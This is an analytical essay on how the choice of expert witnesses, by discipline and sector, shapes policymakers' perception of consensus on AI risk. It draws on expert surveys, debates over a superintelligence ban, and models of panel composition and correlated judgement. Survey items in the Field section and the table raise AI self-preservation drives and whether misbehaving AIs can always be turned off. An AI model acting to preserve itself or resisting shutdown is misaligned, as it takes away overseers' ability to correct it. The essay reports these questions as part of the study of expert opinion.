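# How the Choice of Experts Shapes Policymakers' Sense of Consensus on AI

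## What expert consensus means and where policymakers meet it

Expert consensus is agreement among a large majority of a stated group of experts on the answer to a stated question. Legislators rely on it when they must decide matters they cannot check for themselves, which now include artificial intelligence (AI). Very few of them see a count of expert opinion. They form a belief about how much experts agree by hearing a few witnesses, reading a report or following the news. This belief, called perceived consensus, can be badly wrong even when every expert they heard was competent and honest.

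A small survey illustrates how the choice of experts can affect the consensus policymakers hear. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the same nine statements to 111 people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated one statement, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, averaged 1.57, while engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57. A committee that called only safety researchers as witnesses would hear firm disagreement with the statement, while one that called only industry staff would hear mild agreement. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because all nine of Field's averages for safety researchers correspond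 to multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people produced them.

Real panels can be just as one-sided. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, convened a discussion whose transcript the newsletter Pekingnology published. The panel discussed whether uncontrolled AI development seriously threatens the human race, and whether the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton exaggerates when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Zeng Yi, one of two Chinese experts present, began by agreeing about the threat and mentioned that several people at the table, including him, supported a public call to prohibit superintelligence. A count of the panelists' views would mostly have reflected who was invited.

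### Question, reference group and threshold

A claim of consensus has three parts: a question, a reference group (the set of people whose answers count) and a threshold (the share of them that must agree). If *n* of the *N* people in the reference group give the same answer, the group has a consensus when *n/N* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. The claim is neither true nor false until somebody specifies all three parts.

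Experts can largely agree on one survey question and split on a related one. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The answers are compatible because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to be concerned about it. But a reporter could accurately describe the experts as worried based on the first question or divided based on the second.

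Writers often set the threshold for consensus by taste. Field counts 57% agreement that some AIs may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake, as part of "a broad consensus", but later calls it a moderate one. Field also lists a 51% result on whether advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves among the points of consensus. A threshold of two thirds would exclude both results and keep the 77% one.

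Whether a survey shows consensus depends on which experts are counted. Across Field's whole sample, the average rating for "overstated" was 3.13, close to the neutral 3, because academics made up about two thirds of respondents and averaged 3.27. Taken as a result about AI experts, this shows no consensus, but the safety researchers alone came close to a consensus that the statement is wrong.

Claims of expert consensus sometimes rest on answers to a different question. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a significant threat that deserves a response. Part of their evidence is a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome,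 such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That figure reflects how likely respondents thought the outcome was, not whether they thought it deserved a response. The claim may still be right even though the other 62% did not give so high a chance, because someone who puts the chance at 5% can still want governments to act on it.

### Facts, forecasts and policies

Experts can agree on the facts about AI and still disagree on forecasts or policy. People can craft prompts that get past a model's safeguards, which is a fact anyone can test today. The claim that a far more capable system would escape human control is a forecast. The claim that governments should therefore forbid anyone to build such a system is a policy position, and a person's view of it depends on forecasts, values, and which other dangers that person fears.

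Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, debated a ban on superintelligence with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, they agreed on a good deal. Both held that courts, which make companies pay for harm after it happens, deal badly with rare and enormous disasters. Ball said he had come to see some targeted regulation as necessary because of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Their forecasts were far apart. Tegmark thought superintelligence more dangerous than hydrogen bombs, while Ball gave a 0.01% chance of doom, a figure he later wrote he had made up on the spot. On policy, Tegmark wanted companies to demonstrate safety before release, while Ball wanted standards to develop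 from experience over a decade or more. A legislator could conclude that experts agree on the need for some regulation, or that they agree on almost nothing.

Experts can also be grouped by discipline and sector. Discipline is the field in which a person trained or does research, such as computer science, economics or law. Sector is the kind of organisation a person works for, such as a company, a university, a think tank or a government. Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, both work at MIT, so they share a sector but differ in discipline. A computer scientist who leaves MIT for an AI company changes sector but not discipline. Field sorted respondents by their current work, which is closer to sector than to discipline. "Safety researcher" is strictly neither, since such people work in universities, companies and charities. Records of panels also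 mostly list employers, so if company staff fill half the seats, the records usually do not show whether those people trained as engineers, lawyers or economists.

### Hearings, boards, assessments and the news

Policymakers meet experts in four main places. At hearings, legislative committees question a few witnesses, each speaking for themselves or an employer. Governments appoint experts to advisory boards, usually for longer, and the members may give joint advice. International assessments bring together large groups of authors who review the research and agree on a common text, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. In the news, reporters and editors decide whom to quote. The headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named two of the many signatories, a prince and a computer scientist.

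To show that any of these distorts expert opinion, one must know how a named reference group would answer the same question. Distortion is the difference between the share of the panel that gives a particular answer and the share of the reference group that gives it. A lopsided panel alone does not prove distortion, because the field may be lopsided too. For example, four climate scientists who all blame greenhouse gases for global warming give a fair picture of their field.

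The baselines for AI are uncertain. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Even if all 111 respondents rated the statement on researchers' concern, the 77% who agreed were only about 85 people. The share agreeing among everyone emailed could range from 8%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but Field accepts that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and the size of that effect is unknown.

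There is also a case against judging panels by how closely they match the profession. A committee may want the widest range of arguments, or the few people who know a particular system, and neither aim requires a representative panel. Such a panel can do its job well, but problems arise when the audience treats it as a representative sample. A debate between two experts can then make the field look evenly divided when one side has far more support, which is false balance. Like-minded witnesses can also make a divided field look united, which is false consensus.

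The choice of experts can mislead policymakers about consensus only if four conditions hold. Experts from different disciplines or sectors must answer differently, since a panel of engineers distorts nothing if engineers and lawyers agree. The people who invite experts must favour some groups over others. The write-up or news story must pass on the imbalance without a correction, such as a sentence saying where most experts stand. And the audience must generalise from the few experts it met to the whole field. If any condition fails, policymakers avoid this error, so a count of witnesses by employer is, on its own, weak evidence of what legislators believe.

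### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would be lifted only once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

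The Institute's stated aim was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it set out to change perceived consensus. The list of supporters has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time among the signatories, alongside religious and political figures. One signatory, the technology critic Tristan Harris, wrote that an important global consensus was emerging. The signatures cannot establish a global consensus because the list does not record the experts who declined to sign or never heard of it.

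The condition leaves all three parts of the definition loose: the threshold, the reference group and the question. Field's usage shows that 57% can count as "broad". "Scientific" might refer to machine-learning researchers, everyone who studies AI's effects, or scientists at large. The question varies too. The Statement required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, while the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) requires them to agree that it "can be done" safely. Whether it can be done is mainly a technical matter, but whether it will be done also depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure, which a political scientist may understand better than an engineer. Voters still seem content with the idea. In a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely US voters, which the Institute published with the Declaration, 69% agreed with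 the prohibition and its conditions and 9% disagreed. The poll question, as the Institute reports it, did not specify whose consensus would count.

A condition of this kind also changes who gains from a skewed panel. Visible doubt among experts helps the industry when a government will regulate only once they agree on a danger. But if a government will lift a ban only once experts agree on safety, visible doubt keeps the ban in place. With a threshold of 90%, slightly more than a tenth of the reference group could block its removal indefinitely. Developers would then have reason to want a narrow panel, and their opponents a wide one.

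The Statement does not specify who would certify the consensus. In his debate with Ball, Tegmark suggested that companies submit evidence to independent experts "who don't have money on the line", which in his view excludes company employees. These experts would weigh benefits against harms, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The rule restricts which sector the experts come from but not their discipline. It guards against an obvious conflict of interest but shuts out many of the people who know the systems best. Excluding industry staff might well change the result, since they were the group in Field's survey most inclined to call the risks overstated. Approval by these experts would also differ from consensus, because an agency can approve a product while much of the profession objects. Ball remarked that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, and Tegmark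 accepted the description.

Ball's deeper objection was that a ban would prevent researchers from ever gathering the evidence of safety. To learn whether a superintelligence is safe, he argued, researchers have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting, and if only one sanctioned group may do so, that group has a monopoly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange that followed. In that exchange, Ball wrote that the "until proven safe" part bothered him and that he would have stayed silent about a flat "never". One critic answered that developers can prove safety before they build. thezvi, who signed the Statement, doubted that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He defended the text as an expression of shared intent, with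 detailed policy to come later. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but it would not help a court decide whether the condition had been met.

The legal texts drafted since the Statement leave out its consensus condition. Scher and colleagues offer their treaty as one form the Statement's prohibition could take, but they give the decisions to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that the non-profit ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains a prohibition but no provision for lifting it. The Home Secretary would write the rules on dangerous capabilities, taking into account the best available scientific and technical evidence. Whether a system's dangerous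 skills have materially improved would depend on what a hypothetical "person with relevant expertise in the evaluation of AI capabilities" would think, whereas the Statement relied on the scientific community. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill, so it is unlikely to become law.

The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Roll Call's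 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then need the department's final approval before deploying a system to the public. Officials would decide without anyone having to certify a consensus, and would get scientific and technical advice from a board whose members Sanders's office describes only as "experts on artificial intelligence".

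## What AI experts in different fields and jobs believe

Drawing witnesses from one field or job rather than another can distort the apparent consensus only if those groups hold different views. On many questions they differ little. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers give similar forecasts of what AI will be able to do over the next decade or so, and there is more disagreement within each group than between groups. The groups differ more on some policies and on the chance of catastrophe, where the widest gap is between people who work on AI safety and nearly everyone else.

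### Safety researchers and everyone else

Most of the 1,090 people on Field's email list had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. The safety researchers came mostly from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, the programme under which Field ran the survey.

Respondents chose the option that best described their current work. About 66% were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry, 9% worked on AI safety and 8% did something else. These percentages match counts of 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86 people, which suggests that about a quarter of the 111 did not answer the question. Field notes that only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. The table shows each group's average rating of the nine statements, where 5 means strong agreement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence,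 here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
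| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff differ by at most 0.43 points on any of the nine statements. Safety researchers differ from academics by about a point or more on five of them, and by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated. A committee would therefore hear much the same opinions on these questions if it replaced its professors with company engineers, but not if it replaced them with safety researchers.

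All three groups agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. All three also rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, and industry staff rejected it more firmly than safety researchers did.

Most of the disagreement about whether the risks are overstated was between people in the same kind of job. The published averages are consistent with groups of 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 industry staff. With those sizes, differences between the groups account for only about a fifth of the variance (a measure of spread) in the answers. That fraction is low partly because there were so few safety researchers. If the three groups had been the same size, with the same averages and the same spread within each, it would be about two fifths.

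Field attributes much of the doubt about catastrophic risk to unfamiliarity with the research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as preserving itself. The figure for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was 58%. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

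But the evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in opinion. Causation may also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and then asked for their ratings again. The ratings barely changed, which would be surprising if sceptics simply had not met the arguments.

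The low response rate and the very small group of safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, also limit what the survey can show about selection. Safety researchers may be the best judges of the danger, or they may have chosen safety work because they already feared it. Field grouped respondents by job, so the results cannot show whether training in, say, computer science or law affects their views.

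An older poll shows a similar pattern among people in quite different settings. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a questionnaire sent in 2012 and 2013 to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. When asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the four groups gave similar median answers of 2048, 2040, 2050 and 2050, respectively. They differed much more on whether the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. The two conference groups gave it average probabilities of 18% and 24%, while the Greek researchers gave 6% and the most-cited authors 8%.

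Müller and Bostrom call this a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work, so interest in a particular question may explain the gap better than discipline does. The mix of respondents also affected the overall average, which was 18% because the conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Counting each group equally would have given an average of 14%, and the two technical groups alone would have averaged about 7%.

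### Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts

The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover only one discipline. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, produced the 38% figure that Scher and colleagues cite as evidence of a broad consensus. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, the median respondent in 2022 expected a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. This 13-year shift is larger than the ten-year gap between the earliest and latest of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, so relying on an old survey may mislead a legislator more than relying on the wrong kind of expert. Researchers who are optimistic about the field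 may also be more likely to respond, according to the review, and different wordings of a question produce substantially different results.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to compare a wider range of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 people: highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of companies that build advanced models, and researchers at policy institutes. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey in the first three monthly rounds comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments,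 and about 1,400 members of the public.

Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. Each question has rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as a correct answer. This prevents two people who disagree from each claiming later to have been right, as they can in opinion surveys.

Two of LEAP's four categories, computer science and economics, are disciplines, and the other two, industry and policy, are sectors. Murphy and colleagues assigned people by their current affiliation, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as an industry expert. The comparison is therefore better suited to showing whether a committee's choice among these groups matters than to showing the effect of experts' training.

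Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between the four categories of experts were "small and rarely statistically significant". With 68 to 119 people in each category, the study could have missed moderate differences, but probably not large ones. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress overall. The public expected less still. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

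Individual experts disagreed widely. On work hours, a quarter of them expected 9% or less and another quarter expected more than 30%. They were also split on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. A committee could choose four witnesses from the same end of such a range without favouring any discipline.

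To measure this disagreement, Murphy and colleagues separated it from each expert's own uncertainty. They asked for a low, middle and high forecast, fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, and pooled the distributions. The variance of the pooled distribution then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's distribution + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

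The spread of expert belief comes partly from individuals being unsure and partly from confident people contradicting one another. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. When witnesses each give a single number, policymakers therefore miss the individual uncertainty that makes up about half of the spread, even if they hear from a panel.

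LEAP, like Field's survey, had a low response rate. About 7% of the people on the lists took part, and only 3 to 4% of those in industry. Murphy and colleagues knew who had not replied, so they could measure part of the bias. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, which supports Field's suspicion that people interested in AI safety are more willing to reply. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. The main results hardly changed when the researchers weighted the answers to match the invited group, though weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

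LEAP and Field are compatible. The first three rounds of LEAP covered the pace of AI progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects, while the widest gap in Field was over a statement about catastrophe. LEAP also has no separate category for safety researchers, who may be in any of its four.

Leaders of AI companies have predicted earlier dates for advanced AI than most LEAP experts, including those who work in industry. According to Murphy and colleagues, these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel rejected such early dates. A chief executive and an engineer in the same sector may therefore give a committee very different forecasts, and a record that lists only their employers will not show this difference. Murphy and colleagues support this finding partly by reporting that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario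 by 2030, but the question asked what panelists would say in 2030 about the pace of progress, not how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its description after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Experts and superforecasters later moved closer together on AI's likely impact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists surveyed in April and May 2026 again rated that impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans level 10. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts and superforecasters each gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming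 it does, their median dates were 2050 and 2047, respectively.

### Economists compared with AI specialists

Many of legislators' questions about AI concern jobs and growth, on which economists might be expected to differ from people in the AI field. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, about 2.5% were in the final sample, which had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The study grouped the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts", so the comparison is between one discipline and two sectors, and academic computer scientists had no category of their own.

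All groups expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table compares the two groups' median forecasts for 2050 and the share of each group that supported three policies.

| Question | Economists | AI experts |
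|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2050, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment, 2050, rapid scenario | 6% | 8% |
| Support retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 69% |
| Support a federal job guarantee | 14% | 35% |
| Support a large federal programme to speed up AI | 56% | 35% |

Economists and people who work in AI companies and policy institutes made similar forecasts for the near future and for an ordinary course of events. Their forecasts differed more when they imagined very capable AI 25 years away. On policy, the groups agreed about retraining but differed by about 21 points on a job guarantee and on a federal programme to accelerate AI. Differences that large are probably not due to chance, even with samples this small. The economists more often wanted the government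 to spend heavily on speeding up AI.

Karger and colleagues conclude that the groups differ little compared with the disagreement within each one. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 between 17% and 60%, and the middle half of AI experts covered the same range. A committee that called one economist and one AI expert could find that both expect slow progress or that both doubt it, and their apparent agreement would come from which individuals it happened to call.

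Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about economics, by splitting the variance in their forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about which level would occur accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from individual economists' own uncertainty. If this is right, hearing more witnesses on the speed of AI progress would not reveal the main dispute among economists, which is about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and whether new jobs will replace lost ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario bundled mental and physical abilities together, so two economists who imagined different machines for the same scenario would appear to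 disagree about economics.

### Which experts were right

Agreement between groups is more useful to a policymaker if their shared forecasts turn out to be accurate, but so far many have been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

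Experts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By Todd's account, it had reached 94% by September 2026. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The researchers in that survey had all published at top conferences, so expertise in the relevant discipline did not prevent inaccurate forecasts.

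Economic forecasts have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. An expert group can therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do but right, at least for a while, about its economic effects, so a single reputation for accuracy would not reflect its record on both.

Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to examine, and 18 months is short enough that one surprise, faster progress than the earlier trend, could explain most of the errors. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can only be judged from many forecasts with known outcomes. Todd also treats AI experts as one group, so his results cannot show whether computer scientists did better than economists. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare how accurate each category of experts was as LEAP's questions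 reach their deadlines.

Agreement across disciplines would be strong evidence if the groups had reached it independently. Averaging many judgements removes errors only when people err in different directions, and these experts mostly erred in the same direction. They had read the same news and seen the same benchmark results. The surveys may have added to the shared error, because LEAP and Karger and colleagues both showed participants historical figures alongside the questions. Karger and colleagues suggest that their forecasters may have relied on those figures too heavily. If so, an economist and a computer scientist may agree because they both relied on the same figures.

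Company leaders' better forecasting record complicates proposals such as Tegmark's, under which only experts without a financial interest would judge a system's safety. In 2025, a committee that excluded company leaders because of their financial interest and relied on the LEAP panel's median forecast would have expected slower progress than occurred. But the leaders' better record is in forecasting what AI can do and how fast it improves, and nobody has yet been able to score their safety forecasts in the same way.

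## How the mix of seats changes the apparent majority

Where groups of experts hold different views, as safety researchers and other AI researchers do about catastrophic risk, the amount of agreement a policymaker hears depends on how many seats each group gets. Three numbers for each group are enough to calculate the effect. Let *w* be the group's share of the seats on a panel, *π* its share of the reference group, and *p* the share of its members who agree with a statement. If the panelists hold views typical of their groups, then, summing over all the groups:

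apparent agreement = Σ*wp*

true agreement = Σ*πp*

distortion = Σ(*w* − *π*)*p*

The distortion is zero if each group's share of the seats matches its share of the reference group. It is also zero if all groups agree at the same rate, because a larger share for one group means a smaller share for others. With two groups, the distortion equals the first group's excess share multiplied by the difference between the first group's rate of agreement and the second's.

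Suppose a fifth of a profession works in one branch, where 90% accept a statement, and the rest work in another, where 40% accept it. Overall, half the profession accepts it. A committee that gives each branch half the seats will on average hear 65% agreement. The 15-point increase is the smaller branch's extra share of seats (0.3) multiplied by the gap in acceptance between the branches (0.5). Equal seats here make an evenly divided profession appear to lean one way, even though they seem fair.

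### Panels built from Field's averages

The same calculation works with average ratings instead of percentages. On the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, Field found averages of 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff, where 3 is neutral. The table shows what the average rating would be for different panels if each member gave their group's average. The survey's own mix excludes the 8% of respondents who did other work.

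| Panel | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Two industry staff, one academic | 3.47 |
| The survey's own mix | 3.15 |
| Four academics, one safety researcher | 2.93 |
| Three safety researchers, two academics | 2.25 |

The first panel would leave an impression of mild agreement that the risks are overstated, and the last an impression of clear disagreement.

A small panel cannot always match the profession, even if the organisers try. Safety researchers were about a tenth of the three groups in Field's survey, but a panel of five can give them only no seats or at least a fifth of the seats. If academics fill the other seats, the average is 3.27 without a safety researcher and 2.93 with one, so the panel leans slightly one way or the other whichever the organisers choose.

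These panels are only illustrations, because witnesses do not give average ratings when they testify, and some of the averages come from very few people. If there were seven safety researchers and one had answered 5 instead of 1, their average would have been 2.14 and the last panel would have averaged 2.59, which is closer to neutral but still below it.

The formula also assumes that the people invited are typical of their groups, which organisers can easily avoid. Let *q* be the share who agree among the people actually invited from a group. The distortion then has two parts:

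distortion = Σ(*w* − *π*)*p* + Σ*w*(*q* − *p*)

The first part comes from the mix of groups and the second from the choice of individuals within them. Counting witnesses by discipline or employer can reveal only the first part. On most questions experts disagree more within groups than between them, so the second part can easily be larger.

### Small panels and chance

A panel can mislead even if the people choosing it favour no group or opinion. Suppose 70% of experts in a large field give one answer and 30% the other, and a committee picks its witnesses at random. The table shows how often all the witnesses agree, and how often most of them hold the minority view.

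| Witnesses | All agree | Majority holds the minority view |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 9 | 4% | 10% |

With three witnesses, more than a third of hearings would suggest a unanimous profession, and more than a fifth would get the majority wrong.

Three witnesses who agree are still some evidence of a consensus. In a field split 90 to 10, three witnesses chosen at random will all support the majority view 73% of the time. The chance falls to 34% in a field split 70 to 30, and to 13% for each side in an evenly divided field. Unanimous testimony therefore makes an even split fairly unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the majority is 70% or 90%, which may matter for a law that requires a "broad" consensus.

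Adding witnesses reduces errors due to chance but does not correct a skewed mix. In the example of the two branches, a committee that divided its seats equally would expect to hear 65% agreement whether it called ten witnesses or 100, but the wrong figure would look more reliable coming from the larger panel.

### Experts who share their errors

A large panel can also contain less evidence than its size suggests, because averaging does not remove errors that the experts share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. If *n* equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, they are worth as much as this number of independent experts:

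effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.3, three experts count as 1.9 independent experts, ten as 2.7 and forty as 3.1. The number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, here 3.3, however many experts the committee adds. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who give probabilities.

Correlations between experts' judgements are often high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects measurements from several fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The correlation between the experts' errors may be lower, because experts who are right also agree with each other.

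To explain such figures, Broomell and Budescu treated each judgement as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus random error. Two experts' judgements become more alike when they give the pieces similar weights, and less alike when each makes larger random errors. Agreement depended most on how strongly the pieces of evidence were correlated. If all the evidence points the same way, experts will agree almost regardless of how they weigh it. This may help explain why economists and computer scientists made such similar forecasts about AI.

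A committee that wants an accurate answer therefore has a reason to mix disciplines. According to an analysis by Hogarth that Broomell and Budescu restate, adding experts who lower the average correlation on the panel helps more than adding the best individuals. Suppose three experts from one field each make judgements that correlate 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with one another. The average of their judgements correlates 0.64 with the truth. If three experts from different fields make judgements that correlate only 0.5 with the truth but 0.2 with one another, their average correlates 0.73 with the truth. The second panel is more accurate, even if it does not represent the profession.

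Philosophers have debated whether a layperson should go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who cannot judge the subject matter can choose between experts who contradict each other. He argued that going by the numbers is often a mistake, because opinions that are not independent add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this principle does not hold in general. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives some support to both. A second expert adds something as long as the correlation is below 1, but at 0.8 the two together count as only 1.1 independent experts.

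### How true results can mislead

Correlated experts at least pass on what they believe, and nobody has chosen them for their conclusions. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, studied what happens when somebody does choose, but uses only genuine results from honest scientists. They based their model on the tobacco industry, whose research committee in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research. The model works as follows:

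1. Scientists must decide which of two actions is better, such as an old treatment or a new one. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below half.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, scientists who favour it try it a fixed number of times. The others use the old one and learn nothing new.
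3. Scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
4. Policymakers run no trials. They start out doubtful about the new treatment and update on results from the scientists they listen to.
5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to all the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

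In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

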